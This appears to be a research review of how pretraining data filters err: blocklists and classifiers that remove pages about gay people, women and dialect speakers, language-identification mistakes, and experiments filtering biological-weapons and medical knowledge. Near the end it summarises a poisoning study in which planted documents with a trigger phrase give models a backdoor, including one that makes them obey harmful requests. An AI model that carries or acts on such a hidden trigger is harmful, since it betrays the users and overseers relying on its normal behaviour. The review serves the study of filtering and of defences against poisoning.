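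The filter was more likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found nothing offensive or sexual in 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most pages in this small sample fit the filter's purpose, but the filter also removed ordinary pages about gay people, which a model needs to learn about them beyond offensive or sexual content.

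The blocklist's removal rates differed most between dialects. Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model to assign each page to the variety of English it most resembled. The blocklist removed 42% of pages assigned to African American English and 32% of those assigned to Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English.

These rates depend on another automated label, which also has errors. The dialect model was trained on 60 million tweets, and it assigned 0.07% of the final corpus to African American English. Because that share is so small, other informal writing mislabeled as African American English could make up much of it, even if such mistakes are rare. The dialect label and the blocklist may also depend on the same words. One listed word is a racial slur that some Black speakers have reclaimed, and its presence could lead the model to label a page as African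 American English. A gap in this direction is plausible, since the list bans part of some speakers' everyday vocabulary, but its exact size is uncertain.

The meaning of a listed word can change with time as well as with the speaker. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) found many uses of "bitch" in one collection of historical newspapers, all referring to dogs or other animals. Classifiers can also fail on old text. One trained on modern web pages gave higher toxicity scores to historical documents with many capital letters and reacted too strongly to words such as "army" and "fear".

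Dodge and colleagues recommended that developers stop using blocklists on web text. Many have moved to other methods, but outsiders often cannot tell which ones.

### Seven filters on the same text

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and found eight approaches to keeping harmful text out of pretraining data. These range from lists of banned websites and trained toxicity classifiers to a statement that the developer followed its own safety policy. Early developers often relied on sources such as Wikipedia and applied no harm filter. Some later teams, including C4's, published their filters. Recent reports tend to describe harm filtering in only a sentence or two, and several, including those for GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, do not mention it. Audits therefore cover the filters that developers have published,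 which may differ from those used for the leading models.

Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven reproducible filters on five samples of Common Crawl from August 2024, each with about 103,000 English documents. They identified the people named in each sample, looked them up in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, and grouped them by gender and origin. Their "post-colonial" group includes people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. The percentages below are the shares of mentions that each filter removed.

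| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase, a list of hate-speech terms | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| fastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check, another toxicity classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
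| Quality classifier based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier based on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

When applied to single sentences, the C4 blocklist removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men. The other harm filters also removed more mentions of women than of men from the same group, except for one tie. Some of this difference is what the filters' designers wanted. Among Western women, for example, pornographic actor was the occupation with the most removals. Other removals look like plain errors. The five entries that most often triggered the Hatebase list include "married to" and "of white".

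The effect on the data as a whole is smaller than these comparisons suggest. Women account for 21.5% of all mentions before filtering and 21.2% after the C4 blocklist. The quality filters change the balance far more, and in the opposite direction. The one based on OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users recommended, raises women's share to 24.7%. Stranisci and Hardmeier reasonably do not count this as an effect of harm filtering, but a model's training data reflects every filter applied to it.

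They also tested whether quality filters remove toxic text as a side effect. Following a method from GPT-3's developers, they trained simple classifiers to distinguish 50,000 documents from a trusted source, either Wikipedia or OpenWebText, from 50,000 random web documents. The Wikipedia filter dropped 15% of all sentences but kept 90.5% of those flagged by a word list or toxicity classifier. The OpenWebText filter dropped 45% and kept 69.3% of the flagged sentences. Filtering therefore increased the flagged sentences' share of the data, by about 6% with the Wikipedia filter and 26% with the OpenWebText filter. Good grammar and a formal style evidently do little to distinguish toxic text from other text.

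### What disagreement reveals without gold labels

The toxicity classifiers often flagged different sentences. The fastText classifier flagged 2,649 sentences and profanity-check flagged 2,155, but both flagged only about 950 of the same sentences, or 35.8% of the fastText flags. Stranisci and Hardmeier had no gold labels to determine which classifier was right.

Such a disagreement still limits how accurate the two classifiers can be. If they are supposed to detect the same thing, at least one of them is wrong about each of the roughly 2,900 sentences that only one flagged. The counts don't show whether these errors are false positives or missed toxic sentences, because that depends on which sentences are really toxic. The table shows four possibilities.

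| Sentences that are really toxic | fastText precision | fastText recall | profanity-check precision | profanity-check recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that both flagged | 36% | 100% | 44% | 100% |
| All that fastText flagged | 100% | 100% | 44% | 36% |
| All that profanity-check flagged | 36% | 44% | 100% | 100% |
| All that either flagged | 100% | 69% | 100% | 56% |

The same counts could come from two classifiers that flag too much, two that flag too little, or a perfect one and a poor one. To find out which is closest, someone has to read a sample of the sentences that only one classifier flagged. This takes far fewer gold labels than measuring either classifier from scratch, because it skips the huge number of sentences that neither flagged. However, it doesn't count any toxic sentences that both missed, and those would lower the recall figures further.

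Agreement between filters is weak evidence that they are accurate. Perspective flagged only 459 sentences, and profanity-check also flagged 90% of those. The two may differ mainly in how strict they are, but they could also share mistakes. Filters can disagree without either being wrong. The C4 blocklist mostly matched sexual words and Hatebase mostly matched racist and misogynist ones, so a developer who chooses between them is partly choosing which kind of harmful text to remove.

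*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up audit that added human readers, compared four filters with three guardrails, which are models that screen the inputs and outputs of deployed AI systems. Most filters agreed only weakly with the guardrails, but the C4 blocklist agreed moderately with two of the three (Cohen's kappa of about 0.5). Those two guardrails, with eight billion parameters each, may be reacting to much the same vocabulary as a decade-old word list, although real sexual content would also produce some agreement.

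Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that a filter had flagged, including a description of how to examine a wart, which the fastText classifier had labelled toxic. The researchers had deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the filters' precision on ordinary web text could be quite different from the 11.5% this result suggests. They had also asked the students to weigh the harm of keeping a sentence against the harm of losing it, not to judge whether it was toxic. The students agreed with each other only moderately, with a kappa of 0.46.

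In the follow-up, Stranisci and colleagues calculated how often the C4 blocklist flagged sentences about particular groups, counting only sentences that at least one filter had flagged. Among these, the blocklist flagged 99.3% of sentences that mentioned Central Americans, 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people, and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The share of all sentences about Central Americans that a developer would lose could be far lower.

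### A filter for dangerous biology

Some filters have a narrower purpose than removing toxic text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to train a language model that would lack knowledge useful for making biological weapons. Almost all their gold labels were for scientific papers. The labels came from WMDP, a public benchmark of hazardous knowledge, whose creators had collected 24,453 papers on subjects such as dual-use virology and 66,360 on general biology. The first collection represented the knowledge that the filter should keep out of the model.

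The researchers built the blocklist with Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta. They prompted it to extract scientific terms that seldom appear in general text from each of 15,231 target papers, then to check whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. To remove terms that were too common in ordinary biology, they kept only those with at least 40% of their occurrences in target papers, which left 6,178 terms. Some are the names of particular viruses, but a random sample also includes "bioinformatics", "coronaviruses" and "microcephaly".

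Unlike the C4 rule, this one flagged a document only if it contained at least two listed terms. It flagged 8.42% of the 410 million documents in the main training set, or about 35 million, and the strict version of the filter removed all of them.

A weaker version of the filter used a second labeller to check the flagged documents. O'Brien and colleagues made this labeller by fine-tuning ModernBERT, an encoder model, on about 198,000 labelled examples. They worried that a classifier trained on papers would fail on other kinds of text, so they had a smaller language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. They also added about 75,000 web documents that Llama 3.3 had labelled. ModernBERT scored long documents in pieces, and the filter removed the whole document if any piece scored above the threshold.

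They set that threshold at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the filter could remove documents that only faintly resembled the target domain. In the final phase of training, which used a smaller and more scientific collection, the blocklist alone removed 9.36% of documents, while the two filtering stages together removed 4.96%. With a threshold of 0.5, the two stages would have removed 2.02%.

On a test set of 30,330 documents, the blocklist had a recall of 98.21% and a precision of 44.02%. That precision does not carry over to the web. About 36% of the test documents belonged to the target domain, a far higher share than on the ordinary web. The harmless test documents were also unusually difficult, because they included thousands of biology papers and web documents that the blocklist had already flagged. The blocklist flagged about 69% of the harmless test documents, but its rate on harmless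 web documents must be much lower, because it flagged only 8.42% of all web documents.

A better estimate starts from the share of documents that the blocklist flagged in the real corpus:

precision = recall × base rate / share of documents flagged

Suppose that 0.5% of the corpus belongs to the target domain and that recall is as high as in the test. Precision is then 98.21% × 0.5% / 8.42%, or about 6%, and more than 32 million of the 35 million flagged documents are false positives. The target domain would have to make up 3.8% of the corpus for precision to reach 44%, as it did in the test.

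The 0.5% base rate is only an assumption, but the labelled web documents allow a rough check. O'Brien and colleagues took all of these documents from those the blocklist had flagged, and Llama assigned 8,538 of about 75,000 (11%) to the target domain. If the documents are typical of what the blocklist flags and Llama's labels are right, the blocklist's precision on the web is about 11% and the base rate is close to 1%.

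The recall figure is less reliable than it looks. Every web document in the test set had already met the blocklist's two-term rule, so the blocklist could not miss any of them. The other target documents were papers similar to those that had supplied the terms, or rewritten versions of such papers. The test could not include web pages that described a dangerous technique in everyday language and used fewer than two listed terms.

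O'Brien and colleagues did not measure their filters' accuracy on the actual training data, and they acknowledge that the false-positive rates are probably high. Even the two-stage filter removed, for example, a news report on oil prices during the Covid pandemic, a Wikipedia article on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. The researchers accepted such losses because they preferred removing too much to removing too little, and the filtered models lost much of the target knowledge with little effect on general benchmarks. A developer building a model for public-health work might choose differently, since the filter also removed many ordinary papers on medicine and infectious disease.

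### Harmful pages that filters leave in

A filter that removes many harmless pages can still leave many harmful ones. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala et al., 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, measured how much harmful content remained in C4 and in FineWeb, a newer filtered dataset. It distinguished toxic pages, which promote a harm, from topical pages, which discuss one without promoting it. For example, a page that romanticises suicide is toxic, while a guide to preventing suicide is topical.

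They prompted GPT-4o to label a million pages from each filtered dataset and another million from unfiltered Common Crawl.

| Dataset | Toxic pages | Toxic sexual pages | Topical pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 0.5% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 0.9% | 10.6% |

Toxic sexual pages are about a quarter as common in C4 as in Common Crawl, but pages that promote hate or violence are slightly more common in C4 (0.3% against 0.2%). A blocklist made up mostly of sexual words would produce this pattern, but C4's developers also applied other filters and used an older crawl, so the comparison doesn't prove that the blocklist caused it. Topical pages are more common in both filtered datasets, probably because quality filters remove shopping pages and leave a larger share of news and health information.

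Mendu and colleagues tested their GPT-4o labeller on 491 pages that two specialists had labelled. It found 79% of the toxic pages, with a precision of 87%. Perspective, which developers have used to filter pretraining data, found 51%, with a precision of 80%. Part of the gap arises because Perspective concentrates on hateful, sexual and biased text, while the test also covered misinformation, illegal activity and self-harm.

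The prompt's wording suited one model much better than others. With the same prompt, recall was 55% for Gemini 2 Flash and 23% for Gemma 2 27B. Mendu and colleagues had refined the prompt on GPT-4o, so their accuracy figures apply to that combination of prompt and model. Even GPT-4o did poorly on pages that merely reported a hateful statement or a violent act, and its recall for hate and violence was only 61%. A smaller classifier they trained on GPT-4o's labels made many of the same mistakes.

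The test set cannot show how accurate the estimates for whole datasets are. The specialists assigned 167 toxic labels. If each belongs to a different page, GPT-4o's false-positive rate in the test was about 6%, which is higher than the 4.1% of Common Crawl that it labelled toxic. The rate must be lower on ordinary pages, because most of the test pages came from a pool that an earlier prompt had marked as possibly harmful. But nobody can correct the 4.1% with the Rogan–Gladen formula until someone measures the rate on ordinary pages.

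Uncertainty about the base rate is a particular problem when developers remove a fixed share of the data. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open language model whose developers scored documents in nine languages with a toxicity classifier and removed the top 5% in each language. If 2% of the documents in one language were toxic, even a perfect classifier would lead them to remove three non-toxic documents for every two toxic ones. If 10% were toxic, at least half of the toxic documents would stay. Removing a fixed share lets developers know in advance how much data they will lose, but the number of documents removed does not depend on how many are toxic.

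### Errors in language identification

Before any of these filters run, a language identifier usually labels each page with its language, and developers keep only the languages they want. C4's developers kept a page only if their identifier gave at least a 99% probability that it was English. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, note that identifiers perform worse on non-standard varieties of English. C4's language filter may therefore have removed some pages in African American English before the blocklist was applied, in which case Dodge and colleagues' comparison would not include them.

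Language identification errors most harm languages that are rare on the web. In *Language ID in the Wild*, Caswell, Breiner and colleagues at Google (2020) trained identifiers for up to 1,629 languages. The median F1 score on held-out test text was about 98%. But when people checked the text that such identifiers had collected from the web, only about 5% was in the right language for many of the rarer languages.

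The base rate explains much of this gap. In an example from Caswell and colleagues, the web has 100 billion pages, and 10,000 of them are in the language a developer wants. A language identifier with 99% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.01% finds 9,900 of those pages, but it also mislabels about 10 million pages in other languages, so its precision is only about 0.1%.

Many of the mistakes were also systematic. Half of the text labelled as Oromo, an East African language, consisted of English sentences that contained the word "essay" at least three times. The identifier relied on short sequences of letters, and those in "essay" are common in Oromo. Most of the supposed Chechen text was Russian with a space after every letter. The Uyghur collection was mainly Kazakh and Kyrgyz in Arabic script, because the identifier's training data had those two languages only in Cyrillic. Errors like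 these fill a small language's dataset with one kind of junk text, and more crawling only adds more of it.

Most of the language pairs that *GlotLID* (2023) lists as easily confused are closely related, such as Standard and Egyptian Arabic or Hindi and Awadhi. The paper recommends judging a language identifier by how clean the resulting text collection is rather than by the identifier's false-positive rate.

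*FineWeb2* (2025) reports that documents wrongly identified as being in a rare language sometimes made up more than 90% of its data when it had a widespread relative. Roughly a third of 1,900 languages had contamination scores above 10%. The developers listed words that are common in one language and uncommon in others, then removed documents that did not match. These lists were too strict for some languages, including English-based pidgins, so the developers restored documents whose web addresses pointed to the language. When they checked three languages by hand, precision had improved by almost 30% in some cases. Caswell and colleagues had proposed similar word lists and a stronger neural-network identifier. Their remedies raised the median precision of their datasets from 5.5% to 71.2%.

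More recent tests suggest that language identifiers still make many errors on web text. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues recruited volunteers, mostly native speakers, to label web text in 109 language varieties, and used 373,230 lines of it to test eight identifiers. GlotLID's average F1 score for the languages it covers was 96.5% on professionally translated sentences and 68.6% on the web text. The two tests cover different sets of languages, which may account for part of the difference. CLD2, an older identifier from Google, scored highest on the web text at 79.3%, but it covers only 68 of the 109 varieties.

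Even these scores may be too high. The volunteers received documents that existing identifiers or datasets had assigned to their language, so the test excluded any text that all of them had missed. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues also tried general-purpose language models on a mixture of test sets. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 66.6% on African languages, compared with 90.6% for GlotLID. The real gap may be smaller, because the mixture included Bible text, which is also GlotLID's main source of training data for many rare languages.

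Developers can get cleaner data by combining several language identifiers, but *OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) found that this also substantially reduced coverage of low-resource languages.

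## Pretraining experiments with imperfect filters

Audits show which pages a filter removes or keeps, but not how its mistakes affect a model. To measure that effect, researchers train one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, then compare what the two have learned. Most of these experiments use small models because training from scratch is expensive. Several use a harmless subject, such as medicine or Spanish, in place of a dangerous one.

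### A high-scoring classifier that made the filter worse

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six ways of finding documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their list of names and a fastText classifier took the least compute. They also fine-tuned a small language model on labelled examples, and gave the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet a written description of the forbidden content. The other two methods counted a document as harmful if a language model trained on extra weapons text predicted it much better than an ordinary one did.

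They had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so they had Claude write some. The harmful documents answered questions from WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and the harmless ones answered ordinary chemistry and biology exam questions. They scored every method except the name list by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

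Claude had an F1 score of 0.96 and the fine-tuned small model 0.94, where a score close to 1 requires both high precision and high recall. Running Claude on a whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues filtered with the small model. They trained pairs of models from scratch, replacing the removed documents with others so that both models in a pair had the same amount of data.

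At the threshold they chose, a filter with an F1 of 0.94 lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on tests of general science, mathematics, code and prose. Random guessing scores 25%, so the filter removed only a third of the unfiltered model's margin above chance (2.9 of 8.7 points).

Some of what survived may not be knowledge of weapons. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, more than either of Anthropic's models scored on the benchmark. A model can therefore beat the 25% expected from random guessing without knowing anything dangerous, and the experiment cannot distinguish such guesswork from knowledge that got past the filter.

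Chen and colleagues also tried adding Claude as a second stage after the small model. Although Claude had the best F1, adding it made the filter worse, and accuracy on WMDP was slightly higher than with no filter. They suggest that real web documents differ from the synthetic ones in the test, and that harm is too nuanced to describe in a prompt but can be learned from examples by a fine-tuned model. They tested neither explanation, but the first is plausible because every test document was an answer to an exam question, and Claude was grading text that Claude had written. If the second stage could only clear documents that the first had flagged, it would also have lowered recall however good its judgement was. None of this explains why accuracy was higher than with no filter, but that difference may be noise.

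The researchers read samples of the documents their filter flagged and found that these matched the target. This is some evidence of precision on real text, but they did no comparable check on recall.

### Filters that remove too much

O'Brien and colleagues tested both versions of their deliberately broad biology filter on models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 550 billion tokens. The strict version used only the blocklist throughout training. The weaker version differed only in the last 50 billion tokens, when it kept flagged documents that the ModernBERT classifier cleared.

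To limit guesswork, the researchers dropped every WMDP biology question that three other language models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that shows the model no options and compares the probabilities it assigns to each answer. The filtered models scored near chance on that version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models treated with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text.

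Filtering had a clearer advantage when the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens from the papers that define the target domain, while other safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. WMDP's creators spent more than $200,000 on its papers and questions, so good training data might be harder for an attacker to obtain than computing time. But the filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so a search tool can make up for what filtering keeps a model from learning.

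O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of general ability, but their tests could easily have missed one. They measured knowledge of harmless biology with high-school and college questions. They excluded virology and medical genomics from every test of general knowledge because those subjects overlap with WMDP, but false positives would do the most damage there.

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) review the evidence on filtering for models that anyone can download and modify. They conclude that filtering out a whole scientific field can create a durable safeguard, but filtering for toxicity or narrower scientific topics has not done so. Filtering was also ineffective in one test on OpenAI's gpt-oss. Developers seldom disclose how much text they removed, so outsiders cannot tell whether low recall caused these failures.

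O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering removes knowledge more easily than propensities. A scientific fact is precise and appears in a small set of documents, so a model won't learn it if those documents are removed. But a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or agree to a harmful request, and it can learn what it does need from ordinary text. This explanation fits the results so far, but it remains a hypothesis.

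### When the labeller misses documents

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of misses directly, which none of the experiments above did. The researchers trained a model of 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with the aim of keeping it from learning Spanish. They knew the language of every story, so they could imitate a labeller that missed any chosen share of the Spanish ones.

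The measure of success was the model's loss on Spanish, where a higher loss means worse predictions and so less knowledge. With a plain filter, this loss dropped quickly when even a small share of the Spanish stories went unlabelled.

Their alternative, selective gradient masking, keeps the Spanish stories in the training data but confines what the model learns from them to a few parameters, which the developer later deletes. During training, a gradient determines how much each parameter changes in response to an example. In each layer, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units for the target domain. Each example's label determines how it affects the model.

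| Label | Parameters that make the prediction | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Target domain | All | Reserved only |
| Confidently outside it | General only | General only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. The general parameters can work without the reserved ones because they were trained to do so on the examples in the middle row.

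The method tolerates missed labels because the reserved parameters soon specialise in Spanish. When the model trains on an unlabelled Spanish story, these parameters already contribute much of the prediction, so they also absorb much of the learning. Gradient measurements partly confirm this. Spanish text changed the reserved parameters far more than English text did, but the general parameters received updates of similar size from both languages. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

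Leakage is the number of Spanish tokens from which an ordinary model would learn as much Spanish as the masked model did, divided by the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens in the masked model's training data. With 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled, the masked model learned as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. A plain filter has a leakage of 100% by definition, because the model trains normally on everything the filter misses. For the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Leakage was higher in smaller models.

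The masked model learned English more slowly than the filtered model. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, its final English loss was about what the filtered model had reached 80% of the way through training. When the researchers varied both error rates, plain filtering matched masking at removing Spanish only when the labeller found all of it. Masking had its largest advantage when the labeller found 40–80% of the Spanish.

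A second experiment used real labels. Shilov and colleagues trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using the topics that Wikipedia's classifier assigns to articles. They compared masking against two filters, a weak one that removed articles labelled as biology and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. The penalties in the table show how much less computing an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss, so a penalty of 95% means that it would need only 5% as much.

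| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Both filters improved general knowledge (a negative penalty) because more general text replaced what they removed. Masking removed the most biology knowledge and damaged neighbouring subjects less than the strict filter did, though far more than the weak one. Even the weak filter did well here, which suggests that plain filtering may be good enough when the labels are decent. Shilov and colleagues warn that larger models might learn more from the few examples that are missed.

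These models are tiny by current standards, and a model that predicts biology articles badly could still help with a dangerous experiment. Spanish is also unusually easy to separate from English, because the two languages share few words. Dangerous virology uses mostly the same vocabulary as ordinary virology, so the reserved parameters might specialise less cleanly.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

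If a label applies to a whole document, a developer must either discard a long, otherwise harmless page because of one harmful paragraph or keep that paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, labelled individual tokens instead, to try to keep models from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of related subjects such as biology.

The reference labels came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into features that people can describe. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, and the label then extended to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. A small classifier learned to reproduce these labels and labelled the whole training set. One version of the filter left the tokens marked as medical in the text but did not train the model to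 predict them. The other version also replaced those tokens with a placeholder.

For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering damaged knowledge of biology less than document filtering did. The gap grew with scale. In the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, replacing medical tokens left the model about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Models trained with either kind of filter scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

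The document classifier had an F1 of 0.941 and the token classifier 0.894, each on its own test. These scores are not comparable because one counts documents and the other counts tokens. A correctly labelled document can still contain many harmless words, and its label applies to every word.

To see how much accuracy matters, Rathi and Radford flipped the token classifier's labels at random and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the results. The classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. Flipping a tenth of its labels would raise this to

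0.89 × 0.1 + 0.11 × 0.9 = 18.8%

Even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective when the rate was low, but further increases mattered less when it was high, because most of the benefit was already gone.

The theory that random errors do little harm applies to a model that learns to predict the labels, where errors in opposite directions average out. A language model trained on filtered text learns from whatever the filter keeps. It learns medicine from a medical sentence that the filter misses, and wrongly removing a sentence about gardening doesn't cancel that.

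Rathi and Radford's remedy is to lower the threshold and accept many more false positives. Suppose that 10% of tokens are medical. A filter with 80% recall and a 2% false-positive rate leaves text that is 2.2% medical. If a lower threshold raises recall to 99% and the false-positive rate to 45%, the filter removes half of the text, but only 0.2% of what remains is medical. A large enough model might still learn the other subjects from the remaining half.

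In these experiments, stricter filters gave a better trade-off between removing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge as the models grew. The stricter filters also made the models worse at everything, so the argument that a bad classifier can be a good filter depends on having spare computing power.

The evidence for this remedy is limited because Rathi and Radford lowered the threshold of their best classifier, not of the ones with flipped labels. A lower threshold catches documents that the labeller was unsure about. It cannot undo a flip made after scoring, and it does little to catch harmful documents that the labeller confidently scores as harmless.

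Poor training labels for the classifier did less harm than flipped labels in the filter. Token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents filtered only slightly worse than those trained on token labels. Rathi and Radford also had a weak classifier label the training examples for a stronger one. The stronger classifier became more accurate than the weak one at labelling tokens but was consistently worse at labelling documents, so labelling at a finer scale may make a classifier less sensitive to errors in its training labels.

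Filtering could also make a model harder to control, if it no longer recognises the subjects it ought to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. Models trained on text with the medical tokens replaced were twice as likely as the unfiltered model to refuse medical questions, and they rarely refused anything else. The model trained with medical documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

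### Proportion and count

Two sets of experiments seem to conflict on whether a filter's misses matter as a share of the remaining data or as a number of documents.

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on collections with different shares of unsafe images, such as those showing violence or nudity. An automated judge, LlavaGuard, labelled the training images and then the 10,000 images that each model produced. Nine tenths of the prompts were attempts to get unsafe images.

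| Training images | Share unsafe | Number unsafe | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.9 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.2 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| 8.6 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |

When 96,000 unsafe images made up 1.2% of the training collection, 20.6% of the model's outputs were unsafe, compared with 26.2% when the same images made up 9.6% of a smaller collection. Cutting the collection from 7.9 million images to 1 million while keeping 1.2% of it unsafe did not significantly change the rate of unsafe outputs. The rate was higher with a collection of 100,000 images, but this may be because the model was worse overall.

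Every model processed 25.6 million images in training, so a larger share of unsafe images also meant more encounters with them. This amounted to about three passes through the largest collections but more than 25 through the collections of 1 million. To separate the effect of the share from that of the number of encounters, Friedrich and colleagues trained another model for twice as long on a collection that was 0.6% unsafe. Doubling the training time raised the unsafe rate only from 18.4% to 18.8%, while doubling the share raised it by 1.6 percentage points.

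Even the model trained without any images labelled unsafe produced 16.6% unsafe outputs. The labeller's misses explain only part of this. A majority vote of three other judges flagged 1.0% of the images that LlavaGuard had passed, nearly the share that LlavaGuard had flagged in the original collection. Based on the table, contamination of that size adds three or four percentage points. Removing every image that any of the four judges flagged lowered the rate by three points, to 13.6%.

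Friedrich and colleagues think the remaining unsafe outputs arise mainly because a model can combine harmless elements into a harmful picture. The component that interprets prompts also matters, since replacing it with one trained for safety lowered the rate to 9.6%. The judges may also be wrong about some outputs. Estimates for this model ranged from 9.2% to 19.3% across the four judges, although the rate rose with contamination under all of them. On ordinary prompts, about 1% of outputs were unsafe whatever the training data contained.

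In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attack's success depended on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the training data. Each planted document began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in gibberish. A successful attack makes the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every model from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

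The count also determined the outcome in experiments that fine-tuned models to obey harmful requests containing a trigger. In a separate test, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

Friedrich and colleagues measured how often a property appears in a model's output across many prompts, while Souly and colleagues measured whether a model can learn one response to one rare phrase. A simple model in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) helps explain why the two results differ. It treats a prediction as a vote among the training examples, weighted by their similarity to the prompt. For a request to draw a fight, safe and unsafe pictures of people both carry weight, so adding safe pictures changes the result. After a trigger phrase that appears nowhere else, the planted documents carry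 nearly all the weight, and a billion more clean pages hardly change that. The vote would be just as one-sided with 100 planted documents, so a language model must also need a minimum number of examples before it learns the association.

Dangerous knowledge resembles the trigger in that ordinary pages do not contradict a correct laboratory method. Shilov and colleagues infer from the poisoning result that larger models will need increasingly accurate filters. But the figure of 250 does not apply directly to filtering. If 0.5% of the 410 million documents in O'Brien and colleagues' main training set belonged to the target domain, even a filter with 98% recall would have left about 40,000 of them in. Their filtered models still scored at about chance on questions that did not show the answer options. Planted documents all train the same behavior, whereas the documents a filter misses are spread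 over thousands of facts. A closer parallel would be a single dangerous method described on several hundred missed pages, which none of these experiments tested.

Rathi and Radford found that their filters became more effective as models grew, which seems to suggest the opposite. However, they compared each filtered model with an unfiltered one, and a larger filtered model can fall further behind its unfiltered counterpart but still have more knowledge than a smaller filtered model. They also warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn from a few examples the filters missed. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

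### A filter's preferences in the model's output

The experiment with images suggests that a model roughly reproduces the mixture it trained on. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Bias of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Bias Propagation Through Training*, found the same in text, even for differences that people hardly notice. They trained a classifier to distinguish three datasets that different teams had made from Common Crawl with different filters. It was right 89.76% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. They then tested it on text written by three language models, each trained on one of the datasets, and the classifier matched 89.15% of the samples to the right dataset.

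In a related test, the researchers used random output from a model to estimate how much of its training data came from books, code, Wikipedia and web pages. The estimates were close to the true proportions for most sources. So a filter that systematically favours one kind of page will probably produce a model that writes more like those pages.

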